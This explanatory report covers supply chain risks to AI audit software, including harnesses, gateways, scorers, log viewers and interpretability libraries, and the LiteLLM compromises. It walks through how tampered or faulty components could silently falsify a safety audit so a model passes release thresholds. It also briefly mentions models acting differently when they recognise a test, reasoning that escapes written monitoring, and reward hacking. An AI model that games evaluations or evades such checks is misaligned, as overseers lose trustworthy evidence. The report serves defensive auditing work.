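# Supply chain attacks on the software used to audit and evaluate AI models

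## What software an AI audit depends on, and how it can be attacked

A third-party audit of an AI model is an assessment by people who do not work for the model's developer. The auditors might test whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, or whether the safeguards its developer describes actually work. To do this, they need software that gives the model test tasks, collects its answers, and scores the results. They may also use software that records the numbers passing through the model while it runs. Most of these programs are open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code, and the auditors usually had no part in writing them. Someone who tampers with the code at its source can therefore interfere with an audit without breaking into the auditors' or the developer's computers.

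*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons for audits. First, outsiders bring a scepticism that a developer's own staff may lack, and they have no launch date to meet. Second, buyers, insurers and governments can rely on one shared assessment instead of each testing the model. The paper reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information, which, according to the paper, nobody yet does in full. Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed those problems.

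California and dozens of countries are considering mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require that outside evaluators check the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The measure may well fail, because the House version of the bill has nothing on frontier AI and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The more a sale, an insurance policy or a legal duty depends on an audit result, the more someone stands to gain by changing it.

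### The tools and who uses them

The central tool is the evaluation harness, software that sends test tasks to a model, collects its answers, scores them and logs the run. Many safety auditors use Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released as open source in May 2024. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, usually with a correct answer for each. A solver gets the model's answer, either with a single request or by letting the model work as an agent that runs commands over many turns inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A scorer grades the answer, either by applying a fixed rule, such as checking that the answer contains a hidden string of text, or by using another model to judge it.

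Setting up Inspect takes a few commands. One downloads Inspect from PyPI, the public store of Python packages. A second downloads a package for the company whose model is being tested, and a third saves that company's API key, the secret code that gives access to the model, where the software can read it. The auditor's machine is then running code from several organisations and holding a key that an attacker could want to steal.

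Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own harness with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that every group was building the same secure sandboxes separately, and that rewriting tests to fit a partner's framework had been painful. Apollo listed a loss of control over design decisions, slower new features and weeks of migration work as drawbacks, but not exposure to other people's security failures. METR, another evaluation group, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. AISI reported in June 2026 that other government institutions also use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to it. Many of the about 200 ready-made tests also come from outside contributors. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire invited anyone in the field to submit one.

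When auditors share a harness, one group's bug fix helps everyone. But two auditors who get the same score with the same harness have not fully checked each other, because an error in the harness would make both scores wrong.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, has a different and larger group of users. According to PyPI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page, it is used in hundreds of papers, by dozens of organisations internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere and Mosaic ML, and for a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models. Since December 2025 the basic package has not included the software that runs a model locally. Users add a backend, such as Hugging Face's transformers library or the faster vLLM. The maintainers warn that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of transformers, so a score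 depends on the backend as well as the harness.

The credits for version 0.4.12 (May 2026) of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list contributors with affiliations ranging from Carnegie Mellon and MIT to Mistral AI and a securities firm. Several contributors appear only under handles such as "researcher2" and "nopperl". This has long been normal in open-source projects, but it means an auditor has no practical way to vet everyone whose code is in the tool.

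A harness tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. Auditors with access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can also use an interpretability library to read or change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of methods and tools, singles out TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda originally developed, which lets researchers store, alter, remove or replace activations. The main alternative is NNsight. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), TransformerLens contains its own rewritten version of each type of model, which gives every model the same interface but may introduce small departures from the original. NNsight wraps Hugging Face's code, which keeps the original behaviour, but a change in that code can break an experiment.

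Researchers also use NNsight to access NDIF, a service that runs interpretability experiments on shared remote machines. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. A researcher who uses such a service depends on the operator's installation as well as the library. Brundage and colleagues found that access to model internals remains highly limited, so interpretability libraries probably matter less to outside audits than harnesses do for now. These libraries will matter more if that access expands.

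A gateway library often sits between the harness and the models, passing requests to many model providers through one interface, so an auditor can compare models from five companies using one request format. LiteLLM is the best-known example. It also provides logging, caching and switching to another provider when one fails, according to CrowdStrike's *LiteLLM AI Gateway Collector* documentation. An organisation can run the gateway centrally for all its staff, as the British Ministry of Justice does. The database behind the ministry's *AI Gateway* holds the configuration, the access keys issued to users, data on users and teams, and audit records. Questions, answers and credentials all pass through a gateway, which helps explain why attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 and again that October.

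### What lies underneath

Each of these tools needs other software to run. A package that a tool needs is a dependency, and a dependency of a dependency is a transitive dependency. An auditor who installs one package also gets all of its direct and transitive dependencies, normally from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI. Packages reach the registry through a release pipeline, the automated steps that build a project's code and publish it. Whoever controls the maintainers' accounts also controls this pipeline.

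AISI publishes version 0.3.233 of Inspect on PyPI as two files, a 46.9-megabyte source code archive and a 36.4-megabyte installable package, each with cryptographic hashes that serve as fingerprints. The page also records that the publisher uploaded the release with twine, an ordinary upload program, and not through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts short-lived credentials issued to a named pipeline. This is no sign that anything is wrong with the release, but an ordinary upload usually relies on a stored credential, which an attacker can steal and use.

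The best available figures on the amount of code involved come from *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, April 2026), a study from KTH in Stockholm. The researchers assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to serving the finished model. They used a language model to help propose candidates and kept only those whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, produced 11,508 packages with another 309 million lines. The total is about 392 million lines, with nearly four lines brought in by dependencies for every line in the projects that the builder chose.

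Those line counts exclude comments, blank lines, generated files and vendored code (copies of other projects that a project keeps inside its own). The researchers recorded only direct dependencies for C and C++ software, and they did not map links that package managers don't track, such as a program's reliance on a graphics-card driver, so their count misses some dependencies. The count is still far too high as an estimate for one audit, because the stack includes systems for training models and processing data that an auditor with an API key never installs. The ratio of chosen to unchosen code may apply better to a single audit than the totals do, though a small harness could have quite a different ratio.

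### How an attack gets in, and what it is for

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe the attacker as someone able to tamper with packages, plug-ins, tool manifests, model files or tokenizers (the components that cut text into pieces a model can process). The attacker can take over a maintainer's account or contribute harmful code while posing as a well-meaning contributor. They can also compromise a small package that the target project depends on, the registry that distributes the project's package, or the release pipeline, so that sound source code is turned into a harmful package. Other routes include hosted services, such as gateways and remote research clusters, and the datasets and models that auditors download.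 Cesarano and Monperrus cite an earlier taxonomy by Ladisa and colleagues that lists 107 attack vectors for open-source software in general.

An attacker's goal matters as much to an auditor as how the attacker gets in. Security specialists traditionally protect confidentiality, availability and integrity, which an attacker can threaten in an audit by stealing secrets, disrupting the work and falsifying the results, respectively.

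The familiar danger is theft, since an audit machine may hold API keys, cloud credentials, unpublished test questions and a developer's confidential material. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attackers behind the October release of LiteLLM were after credentials. Stolen credentials can also make further attacks possible. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October attackers used compromised access tokens for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM's developers keep their code, to push and approve the malicious packages.

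An attacker might disrupt an audit by deleting logs or making runs fail until a deadline has passed. This wastes time and money, and a short audit before a model's release may have little time to spare, but the auditors can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

Falsification is a special concern for audits because the auditors may never notice it. A stolen key may show up in a bill or an access log, but auditors have no correct score to compare a false one with, since the audit was meant to produce it. Even a small change can affect the outcome. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 200 hacking tasks. If a model solves 104, wrongly marking five of those as failures lowers its score to 99, and the developer's promise no longer applies.

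The LiteLLM thefts are not evidence that anyone has tried this on an audit, but there is good evidence that a change in a dependency can spoil results without warning, because it has happened by accident. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of some popular models returned their output in a new format. Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. An attacker would aim to cause similarly unnoticed errors on purpose.

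### Why reading the source code is not enough

Inspecting open-source code is not enough to show that the software is safe. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His argument centres on the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs.

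Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with a program whose only output is an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra material. The paper then explains that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next. A compiler can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, for example, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, and the number remains only in the binary.

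Thompson then combined the two observations. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added a second change, which detected when the compiler was translating its own source and inserted both changes again. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could remove both changes from the compiler's source. Every new copy of the compiler and the login program would still be compromised, even though the source of both was clean.

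Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and that it is harder to detect at lower levels. Reading every line of Inspect's source therefore doesn't rule out malicious code, just as reading the login program's source didn't reveal Thompson's backdoor, because the Python interpreter, the installer and the pipeline that built the package all handle the code afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar present-day attack, in which a compromised release pipeline inserts malicious code and still issues valid signatures because the legitimate build system produced the file.

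Reading source code is still useful despite Thompson's argument. He conceded that the cruder version of his attack would not have gone unnoticed for long, and an attacker who has to hide in the compiler has a much harder job than one who can hide malicious code in source that nobody reads. His moral is also impossible to follow literally when the code runs to millions of lines. The attack can be detected, and a commentator on an annotated copy of *Reflections on Trusting Trust* points to a countermeasure in their own doctoral dissertation. Thompson's argument still supports a narrower claim, that source code alone cannot show whether the tools that process it are trustworthy, so an auditor needs some evidence about the installed programs themselves.

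## Which parts of an evaluation harness could give a false result

Suppose auditors use an evaluation harness to send a model 500 harmful requests and count how many it carries out. The developer has promised to hold back any model that complies with more than 5%. This model complies with 40, or 8%, so the developer should hold it back. But if the harness records 30 of those 40 compliances as refusals, the auditors count only 10 and report a rate of 2%, which is too plausible to raise suspicion, and the developer releases the model.

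Most of the 500 requests are questions, but 100 ask the model to do something on a computer, so the harness gives it a sandbox to work in. A request can pass through seven parts of the software before the auditors read the result:

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | False finding a fault could produce | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loading | A dataset file | 500 requests, each with the expected behaviour | A rate for a different set of requests | The number of distinct requests, and a hash of the loaded set |
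| Prompt formatting | A request and a template | The full text for the model | A rate for questions the auditors never meant to ask | The exact text sent |
| Gateway | The text, a model name and settings | The model's reply | A rate for another model, or lost replies taken for refusals | The provider's own record of the request and of the model that answered |
| Sandbox | The model's commands | The results of those commands | A compliant model that looks harmless because its commands failed | Every command, with its output and any error |
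| Scorer | A request and a reply | A mark, "refused" or "complied" | Compliances counted as refusals, or the reverse | The raw replies beside their marks |
| Statistics | 500 marks | A rate with a margin of error | A rate calculated over the wrong number of requests | Counts of marks, errors and unscored replies that add up to 500 |
| Log viewer | The log file | The pages the auditors read | Missing or altered evidence about all the other parts | The raw log, and copies from outside the harness |

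The evidence that such faults can go unnoticed comes from programmers' honest mistakes, which have led to wrong results that passed review and were published. These mistakes are not evidence that anyone has planted a fault.

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, the broadest survey of these mistakes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 reports from the public issue trackers of 57 harnesses. They used a language model, whose labels they had checked against their own, to pick out the 16,560 reports that affected the running of evaluations and sort them by cause. Most of these concerned missing features, poor documentation or missing checks on data. Wrong calculations made up 8.3%, or about 1,370 reports, and more than half of those arose in scoring. A wrong calculation seldom triggers an error message, because the harness produces a plausible number and carries on. The survey counts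 only what users noticed and reported, so it doesn't measure how many wrong calculations are still in use.

### Task loading and prompt formatting

To load a dataset into Inspect, auditors name the column that holds the question and the column that holds the expected answer, as UK AISI's guide shows. If the loaded set differs from the intended one, the result will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. In the example, suppose copies of refused requests replaced 20 of the 40 requests that the model obeys. The run would still contain 500 requests, but the compliance rate would be 4%, under the developer's limit.

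Published safety tests can contain duplicate records. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2* tests whether models help with cyberattacks. Its version history shows that the maintainers removed duplicates from two of its three parts in January 2026. The final score is a simple average, so a request that appeared twice had counted double. The maintainers do not say how much any published score changed.

The expected answers can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a fault in EleutherAI's harness that affected BBQ, a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer. The code relied on the "unknown" answers being at fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the test on a dataset with a different layout, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers.

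The best-known dispute about formatting, in 2023, concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences among three programs for running the test: the original from Berkeley, one in Stanford's HELM harness, and one in EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. The largest LLaMA model scored 0.636 with the original, 0.637 with HELM and 0.488 with EleutherAI's version. Falcon-40B trailed that model on the first two programs but led it by 0.527 to 0.488 on EleutherAI's.

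The prompts differed only slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs also scored the answers differently. Berkeley's compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM let the model write an answer and checked whether it was the right letter. EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of each complete answer, including its wording. Each program worked as intended, so the discrepancy is better described as three different tests sharing a name than as a bug. Volunteers later changed EleutherAI's version to match the original. People noticed the discrepancy because Meta had published a figure to compare with, but auditors using 500 new requests would have no such figure.

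Small differences in prompt wording probably affect scores less than they used to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models on a 198-question science test. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could produce on so few questions.

A harness can also give a false result by leaving out part of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested four models in three agent frameworks on BBQ, and none of the models ever chose "unknown" because the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. This made it look as though the frameworks had made the models much more biased. Gringras found the mistake by reading the exact text that the models received, and notes that the false finding came with a plausible explanation and would have convinced anyone who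 hadn't done the same.

### The gateway

The harness logs the request it sends, but a gateway may change that request afterwards. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) states that the LiteLLM gateway changed requests in this way for several days in July 2026.

The fault affected people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Claude Code had started putting system messages, which carry instructions from the software rather than the user, in the middle of conversations. Older models rejected requests with this layout. A customer wrote a patch that moved all system messages to the start, and LiteLLM included it in version 1.91.0, released on July 4. The requests then succeeded.

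The rearrangement was visible only in the bill. Bedrock caches earlier requests and charges a tenth of the normal price to reread the part of a conversation that matches one, but a message inserted at the start breaks the match. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of successful matches fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. One customer noticed the problem on July 6 and reported it on July 8, and LiteLLM released a corrected version on July 10. Its staff had tested the original patch on single requests instead of long conversations, and none of their automatic checks measured the cache.

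If auditors are testing whether a model obeys an instruction that arrives late in a conversation, moving the instruction to the start changes the test, even if the replies are well formed. LiteLLM's maintainers say the fault had no effect on correctness, and it affected one route that the 500 requests in the example would probably not have taken.

Gateways also keep records, which can lose information even when the requests succeed. FutureSearch, which used LiteLLM's records for billing, found that a fault introduced in June 2026 had stripped the labels from FutureSearch's requests. In the 24 hours before the discovery, LiteLLM served 74,636 requests and kept the labels on none of them. An auditor who relied on such labels would have lost track of which replies belonged to which test.

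Most gateway faults are easier to spot. Apart from the malicious version of October 21, the 2026 incidents that LiteLLM (2026) lists are mainly accidents that made requests fail, crashed the service or broke its web pages. An auditor would notice a run in which nothing worked, so the few faults that cause no visible failure matter more for the accuracy of a result.

A gateway or provider can also return a good answer from the wrong model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records from a test of flattery because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Inspect has had a similar problem with models that it runs through Hugging Face's software. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that, until a fix on October 6, simultaneous requests for different models could all go to the model named in the first request. A refusal rate from such a run might therefore belong to a different model from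 the one being audited.

Settings can also get lost. Epoch AI found that the setting for how much reasoning to do never arrived when it reached an open OpenAI model on Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The model scored the same at "low", "medium" and "high". Other providers returned empty replies or cut them off early. Epoch AI considers provider faults the largest source of evaluation errors, especially for newly released models, which auditors most need to test.

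Suppose 100 of the 500 replies came back empty and the scorer counted them as refusals. If the model complied in 8% of the other 400, the auditors would count 32 compliances and report a rate of 6.4%. The developer would still have to hold the model back, but the reported rate would be much closer to the limit for release.

The harness's log can help auditors check a result if it includes information from the provider. Since October 6, Inspect has logged the IDs that providers attach to requests and responses, so auditors can ask the provider what it received and which model answered. This works only if the provider keeps its own records and is willing to share them, and the check isn't fully independent when the provider is also the developer under audit.

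### The sandbox

In the example, 12 of the 40 compliances come from the 100 requests that involve a computer. The scorer marks these by checking whether the model finished the task. If a broken sandbox makes every command fail, the model will appear to have done nothing harmful in these tasks, and the overall rate will fall to 28 in 500, or 5.6%. The overall conclusion still holds, but anyone who looked only at the computer tasks would see a rate of zero and might conclude that the model is safe to use as an agent.

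A fault can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Position* (2026), an argument that evaluation scores go out of date, describes building a 3,700-line harness for comparing AI agents on research tasks. Two parts of the harness, written in different programming languages, interpreted the same message differently, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. In a test of harmful tasks, the same fault would make a model that failed them look dangerous.

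Sandboxes may also fail on only some tasks, and auditors must then decide whether to leave those tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known programming test because of infrastructure trouble. OpenAI disclosed the number, but if a harness dropped 23 tasks without recording it, readers would assume that all 500 had run.

Reviewers can check a result by reading the agent's commands and their output, but only if the log is complete. On October 28, UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that had allowed an agent's commands to run without being recorded in the transcript or having their output checked.

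### The scorer

The scorer produces the marks, so an error here changes the result directly. One simple way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares this method with a dedicated safety model, using hand-labelled replies to 50 harmful instructions. The phrase search recognised every compliance but only 36% of the refusals. The safety model recognised 88% of the compliances and 84% of the refusals.

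The model obeys 40 of the 500 requests and refuses 460. At those error rates, the phrase search would report a compliance rate of about 67%, which the auditors would surely investigate. The safety model would correctly identify about 35 compliances but mistake about 74 refusals for compliances, giving a rate of 22%. That is nearly three times the true rate of 8%, and the auditors might well believe it. Fifty replies are too few to measure a scorer's accuracy precisely, but when a model rarely complies, even a fairly good scorer can report more false compliances than there are real ones.

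Auditors increasingly use a general-purpose language model as the judge, and different judges can give different results. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two models from different companies to mark replies from 21 open models. The two judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied with harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's marks gave a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, and the other's gave 1.12%.

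The judges differed mostly over replies that gave indirect help or opened with a warning, which people might also disagree about. Some of the gap therefore comes from an unclear definition of compliance, and neither judge is necessarily faulty. But if uncorrupted judges can differ tenfold, an auditor who saw an unusually low rate would have trouble telling whether the judge was corrupted or just lenient.

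The choice of scorer can change a study's conclusions. Gringras calculated that replacing the study's judge with a keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings.

Gringras also documents a bug in scoring code that searched each reply for a single capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. This penalised long replies, which often began with phrases like "I can determine that", but not one-letter replies. Two agent frameworks appeared to differ by 48 percentage points on the same test, but by only 15 after Gringras fixed the code. Reading the replies alongside their marks revealed the bug. Repeating the statistical analysis under many different assumptions had not, because every version used the same wrong marks.

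Inspect's changelog for the autumn of 2026 contains several scoring faults:

- Until September 2, Inspect could count a judge's garbled verdict, such as "CI" where the judge should have written "C" or "I", as "correct".
- Until September 16, it marked multiple-choice answers wrong if the model had put the letter in bold or in mathematical notation.
- Until September 29, it could use the wrong model as judge when one test ran on several models.
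- Until October 6, two of its scorers gave full marks if tidying up the expected answer had left nothing to compare with.

UK AISI does not say which audits these faults affected, if any. A project that looks for its mistakes and publishes them will probably have a long list of fixes, so a shorter list is no reason to prefer another harness.

Faulty grading can persist even in widely used tests. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as Stanford's HELM harness runs it. Human reviewers found about 30 of them invalid. The paper attributes 93% of those cases to the automatic grading and the rest to ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

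Zhao and colleagues report that a bug in EleutherAI's harness gave Llama-3.1-8B nearly perfect scores on every summarisation task in one collection. The bug was discovered when a user compared the scores with published ones. Auditors could catch many such errors earlier with known-answer tests, which check the scorer on replies whose correct scores are already known.

### The statistics

Turning 500 marks into a percentage can give a false result if the harness divides by the wrong number. If the scorer failed to mark 30 of the 40 compliances, and the harness left those replies out of the calculation, the auditors would count 10 compliances in 470 replies and report 2.1%. This is almost the same false result as in the original example, even though no reply received a wrong mark.

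*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, shows how much scores can depend on how unreadable answers are counted. In the most extreme case, dividing the correct answers by the number of readable answers gave a score of 100%, while dividing by the number of questions gave 0.2%. Another test left out unreadable answers for nine of the ten models, and counting them as complete failures lowered scores by up to 85 percentage points.

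Leaving replies out can be reasonable. Since September 2, when auditors use a panel of judges, Inspect has by default left a reply unscored unless more than half of the panel agree on its mark, which avoids settling ties arbitrarily. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that judges disagree most over borderline compliance, so the rule may remove the replies that a safety audit is meant to examine. An audit should report the number of unscored replies beside the percentage.

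A margin of error doesn't protect against wrong marks. For 40 compliances in 500, the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% range of 5.9% to 10.7%. For the false count of 10, it gives 1.1% to 3.6%. The false range lies entirely below the developer's 5% limit, so the auditors would be more confident in a wrong conclusion. The formula accounts for chance in which requests the auditors chose, but it assumes that every mark is right. Zhao and colleagues found that only 13 of the 57 harnesses could calculate any measure of uncertainty, and only five could warn users when scores fell from one run to the next.

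### The log viewer

Most of the checks described so far require someone to read what the harness recorded, usually in a log viewer. A fault in the viewer doesn't change the result, but it can hide evidence that the result is wrong. Until October 6, for example, Inspect's live view occasionally showed model calls with empty inputs if a task finished while someone was viewing it. Until October 28, Inspect could treat a truncated log as empty without reporting an error.

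A fault in the log itself is worse, because opening the raw file won't reveal it. On October 25, UK AISI fixed one that changed a model's recorded inputs and outputs if an agent later edited the message. An auditor reading an affected log would have seen a conversation that never took place in that form, and the viewer's pages would have matched the file. To notice the difference, the auditor would have needed a copy of the messages from outside the harness, such as the provider's record or one saved by separate software during the run.

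## What can go wrong when auditors load a model and read its internals

A harness log records a model's inputs and outputs, but some audit questions concern the computation between them. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request only because it has recognised a test, and its reply may not show this. Auditors who have the weights can look for signs of it in the model's activations. This is called white-box auditing.

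These questions are becoming harder to answer from text alone. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's reasoning may now happen without appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

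### From weights to a finding

An auditor starts by loading the model's files. These include the weights, a configuration file with the model's dimensions and settings, and the tokenizer. They usually also include a chat template, which adds markers showing who wrote each part of a conversation. The loading software builds a network from the configuration and fills it with the weights.

An auditor who loads a model trusts that the files belong to the deployed model, which takes separate evidence to prove, and that the software has built the network correctly. A model built incorrectly can still run but produce inaccurate numbers. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists common mistakes, including wrong settings for encoding word order and a missing cap on the output scores.

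Next, the auditor captures activations as the model processes a text. According to the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, ordinary implementations make weights fairly easy to extract but activations much harder. TransformerLens therefore attaches hooks, small functions that run when the computation reaches a given point and can copy or change the numbers there. The auditor trusts that each hook is where its name suggests and returns everything that passed through that point.

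Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library led to silent bugs at this step. Before that version, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned several items, with the activations first. From 4.54 they returned the activations directly, so code that still took the first item could get the activations for only the first text in a batch.

Dumas built a library, nnterp, that caught this change on the first day. Whenever it loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities (how much weight the model gives each earlier word) add up to 1, that changing an activation affects the output, and that skipping layers works as it should. Dumas describes these as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get past them. For example, the layers of a typical model all have outputs of the same shape, so a shape check can't reveal a hook on the wrong layer.

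Finally, the auditor turns the activations into a finding, often with a probe. A simple probe calculates a score, s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the auditor records a detection. Researchers learn w and b from labelled examples, so the auditor trusts the labels and the training code, and assumes that the probe suits the model as loaded.

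In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire built probes that detect this behaviour in real time. An auditor using such a probe sees a score, which would look much the same if it were calculated from the wrong activations.

### Why the audited model can differ from the deployed one

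Until this year, TransformerLens rebuilt every type of model in its own code. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), written by the library's main maintainer, calls any divergence between a rebuilt model and Hugging Face's version "a latent source of bugs". Version 3.0, released in April, keeps Hugging Face's code and attaches hooks to it through an adapter for each of 48 architectures. The old loader will keep working in all 3.x versions, so an auditor with older code may still be studying a rebuilt model.

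The old loader also changed the weights by default. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the changes, which make some analyses easier. The most important one, folding, concerns the steps where a model rescales its activations before passing them on. The model first normalises a value x, then multiplies it by a learned scale g and adds a learned constant c. The next layer multiplies the result by its own weight, w. Folding moves g and c into that next layer:

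w(gx + c) = (wg)x + wc

Suppose x is 0.5, g is 2, c is 1 and w is 3. Before folding, the rescaling step outputs 2 and the next layer turns that into 6. After folding, the rescaling step outputs 0.5, and the next layer, which now has a weight of 6 and an added constant of 3, still produces 6. The model gives the same answer, but a probe that looks for values above 1 at the rescaling step would flag only the original model.

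Leaving the weights raw can also cause errors. The logit lens, a common method, applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which word the model would have predicted at that stage. According to TransformerLens, raw weights give wrong results when researchers use related methods to work out which parts of the model contributed to a prediction. TransformerLens 3.0 leaves the weights raw unless the user turns on compatibility mode, so an auditor who moves an old analysis to the new loader has to remember to turn it on. Compatibility mode permanently changes the loaded model, so anyone who then wants the raw weights has to load the model again.

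A developer may also serve the model with different software from the auditor's. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a thread on the forum for the serving software vLLM, a user asked why vLLM gave different probabilities from Hugging Face's code. One reply said that vLLM uses its own version of the model and its own kernels, the low-level routines that run on a graphics card (GPU), partly for speed. The differences almost vanished when the user switched to 32-bit numbers. Modular's *logit comparison* advises allowing a tolerance when checking a served model against its reference, because data types, hardware and kernels all cause small discrepancies. Compilers add to these when they merge or reorder operations to make a model faster.

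Sometimes an auditor can't use the same software as the deployed model. For example, to read attention probabilities with nnterp, the auditor has to switch to a slower version of the attention code, because faster versions such as Flash Attention don't expose them.

These discrepancies arise because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the number of GPUs and on how many texts the model processes together (the batch size). The discrepancies are largest in formats with few digits. For example, bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, rounds 1.00012 to 1.

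Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters. They ran four models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, making 12 setups in all. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), a setting that should in theory give the same answer every time. The table shows how much accuracy varied across the 12 setups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as a standard deviation in percentage points:

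| Model | bfloat16 | 16-bit (FP16) | 32-bit (FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models, which write out long chains of reasoning, varied most. AIME has only 30 questions, so a difference of 9 percentage points is about three answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same two models varied by only 1.0 and 1.6 points in bfloat16. Their answers varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per question on AIME.

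A tiny rounding difference can change a model's answer because two tokens are sometimes almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the model chooses a different word, everything after it can change, so an auditor who reads activations from that point on is studying a different answer from the one the deployed model gave. Auditors can avoid this by feeding the deployed model's answer into their own copy, though small differences in the activations will remain.

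Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision for anyone who relies on a single run, and they provide a patch for vLLM that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Calculating in 32 bits makes results easier to reproduce, but if the developer serves the model in bfloat16, the audited calculation differs slightly more from the deployed one.

Models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, are especially sensitive to small errors, which can change which expert is chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, a model of this kind, running in half precision, the errors in output scores relative to the default version had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

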